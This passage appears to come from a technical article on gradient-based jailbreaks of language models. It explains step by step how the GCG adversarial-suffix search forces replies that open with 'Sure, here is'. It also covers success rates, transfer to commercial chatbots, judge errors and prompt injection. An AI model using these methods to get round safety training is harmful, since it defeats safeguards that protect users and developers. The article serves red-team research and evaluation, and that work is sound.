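# Gradient access and optimization-based jailbreaks of language models

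## Levels of model access and how jailbreaks are measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, using role-play, persuasion or translation. Others are found by a program that repeatedly tests changes to the input and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these optimization-based attacks, whether or not they use gradients. A gradient measures how each part of the input affects the model's output, and computing one requires deeper access to the model than a chat window gives. How much this access helps an attacker matters to developers deciding what to release and to outside testers, who can usually do little more than send prompts.

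### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and then does arithmetic on these lists using its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers set during training. This gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

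Training on large amounts of text gives a model some abilities that its developer doesn't want to make available. The developer therefore trains it further on example answers and human preferences until it is likely to refuse harmful requests. The model can still have those abilities after this training, which is why attackers try to get around the refusals.

A search needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. A common choice starts from a target string, the opening words of a compliant reply, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. If the input is x and the target consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

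L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the request is for a haiku and the target is "Sure, here is", treated as three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. If a change of one word in the request lifts the first probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.71, and the search keeps the change. A low loss is still not a jailbreak. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that Google's Gemma-7b quickly gave the target words a high probability, then often refused right after them. (This happened only when a safety-minded system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, was present.)

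The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input embeddings changes. One backward pass, which works through the network's arithmetic from the loss back to the input, computes all of these rates together. They describe the effects of very small changes to the numbers, but someone typing text can't make changes that small. Replacing "poem" with "verse" replaces one list of numbers with another, and there is no valid text in between. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways, and they consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable.

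### Four levels of access

Authors define the named levels of access differently, so it is simpler to sort attackers by what they can access. Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who sees output probabilities as "black-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same attacker as "grey-box", along with people who can observe some of the model's internal states or fine-tune it on their own data.

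| Access | What the attacker gets | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sends prompts and reads replies | Black-box |
| Scores | Also sees output probabilities | Grey-box, or black-box with logits |
| Gradients | Also computes how outputs change with inputs | White-box |
| Full weights | Holds the model itself and can run, inspect and retrain it | White-box, open-weight |

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute its gradients, so gradient access is a separate question only for closed models. Outsiders reach these through an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer could in principle return gradients through the API without releasing the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe this arrangement and warn that gradients and internal states also make the model easier to reverse-engineer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026),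 most third-party evaluations work with black-box access, which does not include gradients.

An attacker with a model's weights can also fine-tune its refusals away, without a clever prompt. NIST lists this attack separately from jailbreaking. So a jailbreak computed on an open model is often most interesting for how well it transfers to models whose weights the attacker lacks.

### What a success rate counts

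The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than individual attempts. If an attacker tries one request 400 times and succeeds once, that request counts as a full success.

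A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1 percent, 392 tries give a 98 percent chance of at least one success. One paper reported an 89 percent success rate for its own method, which varied the model's sampling settings, and 31 percent for GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known gradient attack). Chouldechova and colleagues found that this comparison used the best of 392 replies per request for the paper's own method but a single reply for GCG.

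Repeating a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unaltered harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2-7B 100 times, at an ordinary setting for randomness. Half of the requests produced at least one reply that counted as harmful, even under a fairly demanding judge. An elaborate attack that makes many attempts therefore has to outperform plain repetition before its success can be attributed to its search.

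### Who decides that a reply is harmful

The oldest way to measure a jailbreak's success is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if none appear. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it also counts replies that are gibberish or answer a different question. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and measured a success rate of 96.0 percent across three models with keyword matching. When they used a language model to score the same attack for refusal, specificity and convincingness, the result was 2.7 percent. They also read 50 selected replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

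GCG's success rate falls less, though still a lot, when a classifier or language model replaces keyword matching as the judge. Pooled across the three models in that study, it was 66 percent by keywords, 21 percent by a trained classifier and 27 percent by the language model. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports a drop on one very small model, from 93.3 percent by keywords to 62.6 percent when OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge.

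Automated judges that assess a reply's meaning are either classifiers trained for the task or general language models given written instructions. Researchers check both against human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect and don't always agree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of replies on which three annotators reached an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 would be perfect.

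In one of the larger checks of automated judges, Boreiko and colleagues hand-labeled 2,000 replies from four open models under five attacks. The attacks used 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Two of the researchers labeled each reply independently, without knowing which attack or model had produced it. They counted a reply as a jailbreak only if it was harmful and relevant to the request. The team then ran six automated judges on the same replies. A false positive is a failed attack that the judge labels a success, and a false negative is a successful attack that the judge labels a failure.

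| Judge | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Expected reported rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, the researchers' own instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% | 20% |
| Llama2-13B, HarmBench classifier | 92% | 4% | 18% | 27% |
| Gemma2-9B | 91% | 8% | 14% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard2-8B | 89% | 10% | 13% | 33% |
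| LlamaGuard-7B | 77% | 8% | 52% | 20% |

The last column is arithmetic, and follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues set out. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

(1 − false negative rate) × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

If the true success rate is 30 percent, the rate measured with the HarmBench classifier is 0.82 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.70, or about 27 percent. Depending on the classifier, the same attack on the same model could appear at 20 percent in one paper and 35 percent in another. Two of the rows use the same underlying model to judge responses, but with different instructions. Changing the instructions, mainly by listing the kinds of content to treat as harmful, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 42 to 6 percent and tripled the false alarms.

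The table has no keyword judge, but *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested one on a smaller set of 100 replies. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts 62 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 53.2 percent and a false negative rate of 13.2 percent. At those error rates, the formula gives a reported rate of 63 percent when the true rate is 30 percent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 56 percent agreement for a similar string-matching judge on 200 replies.

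Newer judges do somewhat better but still disagree with human labels on some replies. In Mu's comparison, the best of six judges matched human labels on 92.3 percent of 400 replies, compared with 88.3 percent for the HarmBench classifier. The best judge breaks each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacked and plain requests, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. Selection explains part of the difference. People labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A judge can therefore be accurate on a mixed set of replies and near chance on the hard ones. But the hard replies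 are where attacks differ from one another, and errors accumulate when an attack samples many replies. If errors were independent, a judge with a false positive rate of 4 percent would flag at least one of 50 harmless replies 87 percent of the time.

Using one judge throughout a study only partly solves this problem, because the judge's error rates can vary with the attack and the target. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The expected reported rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on the first model and the reverse on the second. Reported differences of about ten points are therefore suspect, especially between papers.

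### What an attack costs

Calls to the target model are the easiest part of an attack's effort to count, and the provider of a closed model can count them too. GCG's standard settings use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token suffix. Any provider would probably notice that many harmful requests from one customer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers lost accounts merely for submitting harmful text to commercial models for judging. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks with equal numbers of replies can require different amounts of computation, because gradients, helper models and longer replies all add to it.

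FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure that work in a way that does not depend on the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues use the common estimates. A forward pass, which runs the model once on some text, costs about 2 operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward one. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens of text:

- forward pass: 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion FLOPs
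- backward pass: 2.8 trillion FLOPs
- one gradient, which needs both: 4.2 trillion FLOPs

Computing a gradient therefore takes as much compute as three blind trials, so it is worthwhile if it spares the attacker more than three. At the same length, 256,000 forward passes take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This estimate excludes earlier work, such as developing a template, so an attack that starts from a ready-made template appears to need little compute, and a jailbreak copied from a website would appear to need none.

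Researchers can compare attacks on closed and open models by their cost in dollars. A closed model's parameter count is often secret, which rules out a FLOP estimate, but its price per token is public. On an open model, the attacker pays for computer time. Dollar figures go out of date quickly as prices fall, and they leave out the skilled hours spent tuning the attack.

Some researchers deliberately ignore how much computing power an attack uses. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power, arguing that a defense was never secure if a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run these models) can break it within 24 hours. This is reasonable for testing whether a defense holds, but less useful for judging how much gradient access helps, since an attack with weaker access might reach the same result using a hundred times the computing power, or a tenth of it.

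### Universal attacks and prompt injections

The effort an attack takes also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. An attacker who targets a single request has to start over for the next one, whereas a universal attack is one piece of text that works across many requests, so even a long search takes little compute per request. Universality is separate from transfer, which means working across models, and an attack can have either property without the other.

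Some experiments in this field test prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions, whereas in a prompt injection, as Nasr and colleagues use the term, an outsider works against the user, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the user's AI assistant will read. Prompt injection is possible because, as NIST explains, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no dependable way to tell them apart. NIST uses the term more broadly. It calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for users who try to override the developer's instructions themselves.

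The same search methods work for jailbreaks and prompt injection, since an optimizer can push a model toward "Sure, here is" or toward a command to send an email. In a prompt injection test, success often means that the model printed a fixed phrase or carried out a particular action. A program can check this exactly, which avoids much of the judge error found in jailbreak results.

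## How the greedy coordinate gradient attack works

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens that an attacker adds after a request to make the model answer it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack when people still wrote most working jailbreaks by hand. Earlier automatic searches against safety-trained chat models had mostly failed, even with full access to the weights. GCG succeeded with components similar to existing ones, and the paper describes it as a simple extension of a 2020 method for writing prompts.

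### Gradients over text before GCG

Text can't change in the tiny steps that a gradient describes. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got around this by using the gradient as a forecast. Their target was a small neural network that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. The network received each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, holding a 1 for the character present and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one entry to another. If gₐ and g_b are the gradient's values at those two entries, the swap should change the loss by about

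ΔL ≈ g_b − gₐ

One forward and one backward pass give these values for every character at every position. For a 200-character article and a 70-character alphabet, this produces about 14,000 predictions using roughly the compute of three runs of the model. Testing every swap directly would take about 14,000 runs.

Here the attacker wanted to raise the loss on the correct topic, and changing a single letter was sometimes enough. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57 percent confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95 percent. When one change was not enough, the attack made several in a row, keeping the ten most promising versions at each stage. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of articles, even when success required 90 percent confidence in the wrong topic. Trying random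 character changes without gradients succeeded less often.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to find fixed token sequences that cause the same error when added to any input. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, such triggers cut accuracy on pairs where it does follow (the "entailment" class) from 89.94 percent to 0.55 percent.

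GCG extends *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a method with the harmless purpose of finding out what language models already know without further training. AutoPrompt turns tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions and uses a search to choose some of the words. For film reviews, it added the same few "trigger" tokens after every review, so that the word the model put in the blank would show whether the review was positive. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for a prompt that the researchers wrote themselves. The best triggers were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to write.

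AutoPrompt also changed how the search uses the gradient. At one trigger position, it takes the k tokens with the best forecasts, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that does best. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a related search to find tokens that make models malfunction, HotFlip tests one candidate per step and so depends on an accurate forecast, while AutoPrompt and GCG test large batches to make up for inaccurate forecasts.

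### The target and the gradient

GCG tries to make the model open its reply with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The loss is again the negative log-probability of the target, and only the suffix s changes:

L(s) = −log p(target | request, s)

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but a request has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign some of them a much higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to one request. A target of "Sure" alone would be too general, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce it. The target therefore repeats the request.

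GCG then computes a HotFlip-style forecast for tokens instead of characters. Each position in the suffix has a one-hot vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings, so the gradient at the entry for token w is

score(i, w) = E(w) · ∂L/∂xᵢ

where E(w) is the embedding of w, xᵢ is the embedding now at position i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The forecast for a swap is the new token's score minus the current token's score. Since the current token is the same for every candidate at a position, GCG can rank candidates there by the new token's score alone. The most negative score promises the largest fall in the loss.

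Llama-2, used in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token swaps. One backward pass estimates how each swap would change the loss.

### One step of the search

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative scores.
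3. Make 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The search repeats this 500 times. It is "greedy" because it always keeps the best swap it has just tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The 20 shortlists together hold 5,120 swaps, less than 1 percent of all possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of the 5,120. The published algorithm does not compare the winning copy with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

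An invented example shows why the fourth step is necessary. The request is for a haiku, the target is "Sure, here is a haiku", and the current suffix gives a loss of 3.0, so the model would open with the target about 5 percent of the time (e⁻³·⁰ ≈ 0.05). The search considers four replacements for the word "lamp" in the suffix.

| Replacement | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
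| "verse" | −1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| "poem" | −0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| "write" | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| "tax" | +0.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "verse", the word it ranks first, and slightly increase the loss. With a shortlist of three, GCG drops "tax", the worst of the four words, without testing it. It then runs the model on the other three and chooses "poem", which lowers the loss to 2.2 and raises the probability of the target to about 11 percent.

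Forecasts go wrong in this way because the slope of the loss can change a great deal between one token's embedding and another's.

*ADAPT* (2026) measured how unreliable the gradient's forecasts are on a harmless task, finding short texts that strongly activate particular features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Features are patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to a concept. The experiment drew candidates from the 1,024 tokens that GCG's gradient ranked highest and checked which of them improved the text. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranking, so a token near the bottom of the shortlist was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. But the largest improvements clustered near the top. The gradient also underestimated many useful swaps, and the most underestimated tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting.

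When the experiment drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the ones that helped tended to have better gradient scores. The scores are therefore informative, but this evidence suggests they are a weak filter that occasionally finds an unusually good swap. A jailbreak uses a different loss, so the scores could be more or less accurate there.

### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues optimized the suffix on 25 harmful requests at once to make it universal. Each request has its own target, which restates the request. The search clips each request's gradient to a standard length so that no single request dominates the sum. It then sums the gradients to make the shortlists, and sums the losses to choose the winning copy.

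The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. The researchers found that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

The same sums can include several models if the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues summed over two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, to make suffixes that might also work on closed models.

### What the search costs

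Most of GCG's computation goes into testing candidates. The table below applies the earlier estimates to a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens of text.

| | Per step | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 4.2 × 10¹² FLOPs | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| 512 forward passes | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |

Computing the gradient accounts for about 0.6 percent of the total operations, and the 256,000 forward passes account for the rest. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about an hour. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, report 81 minutes for a GCG run on their hardware.

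A universal suffix takes more compute to find because the attack has to test each candidate on multiple requests. With 25 requests, this could take up to 6.4 million forward passes, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but the actual total is lower because the attack adds the requests gradually.

Using the gradient takes far less computation than testing every possible swap. Running the model on all 640,000 swaps would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for a single step, more than twice as much as GCG's entire run. Zou and colleagues report that exhaustive search typically works well but is impractical in most settings.

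However, an attacker without gradients doesn't have to test every swap. If they can see the loss, they could test 512 random swaps per step with almost exactly as much compute as GCG uses. The value of the gradient therefore depends on how much better the swaps it shortlists are than random ones. The original experiments don't measure this, because all four methods that Zou and colleagues compared use gradients.

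### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. They attacked two open chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna-7B was trained on replies written by ChatGPT, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is the safety-trained chat version of Llama-2.

In the hardest test, the attack had to make a model print an exact harmful string. The researchers used 100 strings, averaging 16 tokens each. The attacker controlled the whole prompt, so no request preceded the 20 optimized tokens. In the second test, the researchers optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. In the third, they optimized one universal suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

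| Method | Exact string: Vicuna | Exact string: Llama-2 | Own suffix: Vicuna | Own suffix: Llama-2 | Universal suffix, new requests: Vicuna | Universal suffix, new requests: Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

PEZ and GBDA follow the gradient more directly than AutoPrompt and GCG, which use it only to propose tokens and then test them. PEZ adjusts a list of numbers for each position and keeps rounding it to the nearest real token, while GBDA adjusts the probabilities of choosing each token. AutoPrompt and GCG did much better. PEZ and GBDA had the same access to the models as GCG, but neither made a model produce any of the exact target strings, even with 16 parallel attempts per target, so gradient access alone was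 not enough to jailbreak these models.

AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests all its candidates there, whereas GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. Neither access nor compute explains the gap between their results, since both methods were given the same shortlist size, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. Spreading the candidates probably helps because some positions have little left to gain at any moment, and a step that tests only one of those is mostly wasted. On Llama-2, this change raised the success rate from 3 to 57 percent on exact strings, and from 35 to 84 percent with a universal suffix. On Vicuna, it made almost no difference for harmful requests, because AutoPrompt already succeeded on at least 95 percent of them.

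Surprisingly, a universal suffix worked on 84 percent of requests outside its training set on Llama-2, while suffixes optimized for individual requests worked on only 56 percent. The universal search could use up to 25 times as much computation, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that a suffix optimized on many requests can't work by exploiting the quirks of one target phrase, so it must weaken refusals more generally.

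The finished suffixes are mostly gibberish, but one contained a readable fragment that amounted to an instruction to restate the request and begin with "Sure". The search produced this even though it started from a row of exclamation marks and did not favor real sentences. Zou and colleagues noticed more structure of this kind when they optimized on several requests and models together.

### How keyword judging inflated GCG's success

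Later tests found much lower success rates for GCG on some of the same models, partly because they used different methods to judge replies. Keyword judging is especially unreliable for GCG because the attack pushes the model toward an affirmative opening, and a reply that begins "Sure, here is" will usually pass a keyword check whatever comes next. *SlotGCG* (2026), which tests a variant of the attack, uses GPT-4 as a judge for this reason.

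Cakar and colleagues report the largest gap between keyword and classifier results. They optimized a universal GCG suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 200 steps and tested it on harmful requests not used in the search. Its success rate was 76 percent by keyword matching but 0 percent by both LlamaGuard and the HarmBench classifier. The keyword rate was 39 percent even without a suffix, so about half of the apparent success did not depend on the attack.

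The two classifiers could recognize harmful replies from this model. They flagged 54 and 62 percent of replies when the researchers switched off refusals by editing the model's internal activity. The suffix seems mostly to have suppressed the model's usual refusal phrases, without getting it to give harmful answers.

This doesn't mean that GCG fails on Llama-2, because Cakar and colleagues ran fewer than half the usual number of steps and tested a single suffix. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, they measured a success rate of 40 percent on the same model, below the original 56 percent.

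### Newer and larger models

The table below gives GCG's success rates on harmful requests from AdvBench when a language model judges the replies. The rows with GPT-4 as judge come from Eddoubi and colleagues, and those with GPT-4o come from Tan and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 94% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 91% |
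| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 7 billion | GPT-4 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.5 billion | GPT-4o | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | GPT-4o | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | GPT-4o | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that a larger model's loss is harder to minimize because it has more points where the search can get stuck. But the three models they tested come from three developers and differ in much more than size. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reasons in writing before it answers. The five models that Eddoubi and colleagues tested are all about the same size, yet GCG's success on them ranges from 11 to 94 percent. Differences in training can evidently matter as much as a large difference in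 size.

GCG's success rate also depends on the kind of request. Against GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on 12.3 percent of a set of harmful coding requests, three times its rate on AdvBench. Against Llama-3.2-1B, it succeeded on 63.4 percent of the coding requests. Tan and colleagues think harmful intent may be harder for a model to recognize in a request for code.

The position of the optimized tokens also affects how often GCG succeeds. Eddoubi and colleagues ran the attack with the tokens before the request as well as after it. Moving them to the front raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45 to 60 percent but lowered it on Mistral from 94 to 71 percent. A test that only tries suffixes can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

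Comparing models from one family is a cleaner test of the effect of size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) ran GCG on Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. It counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack, because the smallest model refused little more than half of all requests to begin with. The attack's success rate fell steadily as the models grew.

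Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models seem to learn more from each example of it. To support this, they ran GCG on models without safety training that classify text, such as spam or film reviews, and counted an attack as successful if it caused a wrong answer. Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. GCG fooled the smallest film-review classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, almost every time, and one with 12 billion less than 20 percent of the time. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

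On the same spam task, GCG succeeded about half the time when given one-millionth of the model's pretraining compute. After the researchers briefly trained the classifiers on GCG's attacks, using 0.001 percent of the pretraining compute, GCG succeeded less than 10 percent of the time with the same amount of compute as before. For comparison, a standard GCG run against Llama-2-7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes about four-millionths of that model's pretraining compute.

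The amount of computation also affects how to read the low figure for GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 tests per suffix, about one-thirteenth of the standard number. Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rises smoothly with compute, and they fit the rise with

log[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a · log κ + b

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the compute, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. If a were 0.5, an invented but convenient value, 13 times as much compute would raise a success rate of 4 percent to about 13 percent. The fits come from classifiers, so they can't predict the result for a chat model, but they are a reason not to treat 4 percent as a ceiling.

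To fit larger models on the available chips, researchers often store the weights with less precision. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used 4 bits per weight for every model it attacked, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3. The paper suggests that this rounding severely weakens GCG, possibly because it adds errors to the gradient. A low success rate on a compressed model may therefore reflect the compression as well as the model's size or training.

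## Do attacks computed on open models work on closed ones?

The developer of a closed model can withhold its gradients, but an attacker can use an open model's gradients to optimize a prompt and then send that prompt to the closed model. The open model serves as a surrogate, and the attack transfers if it also works on the closed model. Withholding gradients therefore protects a closed model only from attacks that don't transfer.

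Three different things can transfer between models:

- **A string:** the exact text of an attack, such as a GCG suffix, works unchanged on another model.
- **A strategy:** a way of putting a request in ordinary language works on another model, perhaps after some rewording.
- **An algorithm:** a search procedure developed on one model also finds attacks on another.

GCG transfers easily as an algorithm because it runs on any model whose gradients the attacker can compute. Claudini, a project in which AI agents improve attack algorithms, tests this kind of transfer. Withholding a model's gradients stops attackers from running GCG on it. Attack strings and strategies are the main concern for closed models because attackers need only a chat window to use them.

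### The 2023 test on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and tried them on five closed ones. Two suffixes came from separate runs that each used both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. A third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each run used 25 harmful requests, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps. They made a fourth suffix by joining the other three, and tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

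| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
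| At least one of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is the "ensemble" result, which counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes works. The paper's running text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9 and 53.6 percent. The attack had more chances to succeed against Google's PaLM-2 than against the other models, because the researchers sampled eight of its replies to each prompt and needed only one success. With four suffixes, that allows up to 32 replies per request.

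The attack sent the other closed models at most four messages per request, so almost all of its computation ran on the attacker's own machines. No single suffix worked best on every model. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 percent but lowered it on GPT-4. The joined suffix worked very well on GPT-3.5, but its length often led GPT-4 to misinterpret the input and reply with a request for clarification.

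One of the researchers also reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

### Overfitting and imitation

Optimizing a suffix for longer can make it transfer less well. When Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss on these surrogate models fell steeply in the first half of the run and then flattened out. Success on closed models rose in the first half, then declined while the loss was still falling slightly. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting. Early token swaps probably weaken refusals in a way that works across many models, while later ones exploit peculiarities of the surrogates.

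An attacker can't find the best stopping point from the surrogates' loss alone. They would have to try intermediate suffixes on the target or on another open model left out of the search. The 2023 test used the suffixes with the lowest loss, so its success rates may understate what the same surrogates could have produced.

Zou and colleagues conjectured that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it roughly a distilled copy, meaning a model trained to imitate another model's outputs. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. The low success rate on Claude 2 might therefore reflect the lack of a similar copy of Claude. In another experiment, suffixes computed on a LLaMA model fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across a group of closed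 models. That average doesn't show whether they worked especially well on Claude, as they should if the conjecture is right.

In newer tests, suffixes also transferred better to GPT-3.5 than to other closed models, but the cause is still unclear. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search to optimize a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B, which succeeded 82 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the surrogate, and a version of GCG still succeeded on 57.3 percent of requests on GPT-3.5 and 6.7 percent on GPT-4. Meta did not train Llama-2 to imitate ChatGPT, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been easier to attack.

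### Failed transfer between open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimization with the three sets of surrogates that had worked best in 2023. They made three suffixes with each set and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the rate of harmful replies compared with the plain request, counting any decrease as zero. They replaced keyword matching with the LlamaGuard classifier and chose requests from a more varied subset of AdvBench, because 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb".

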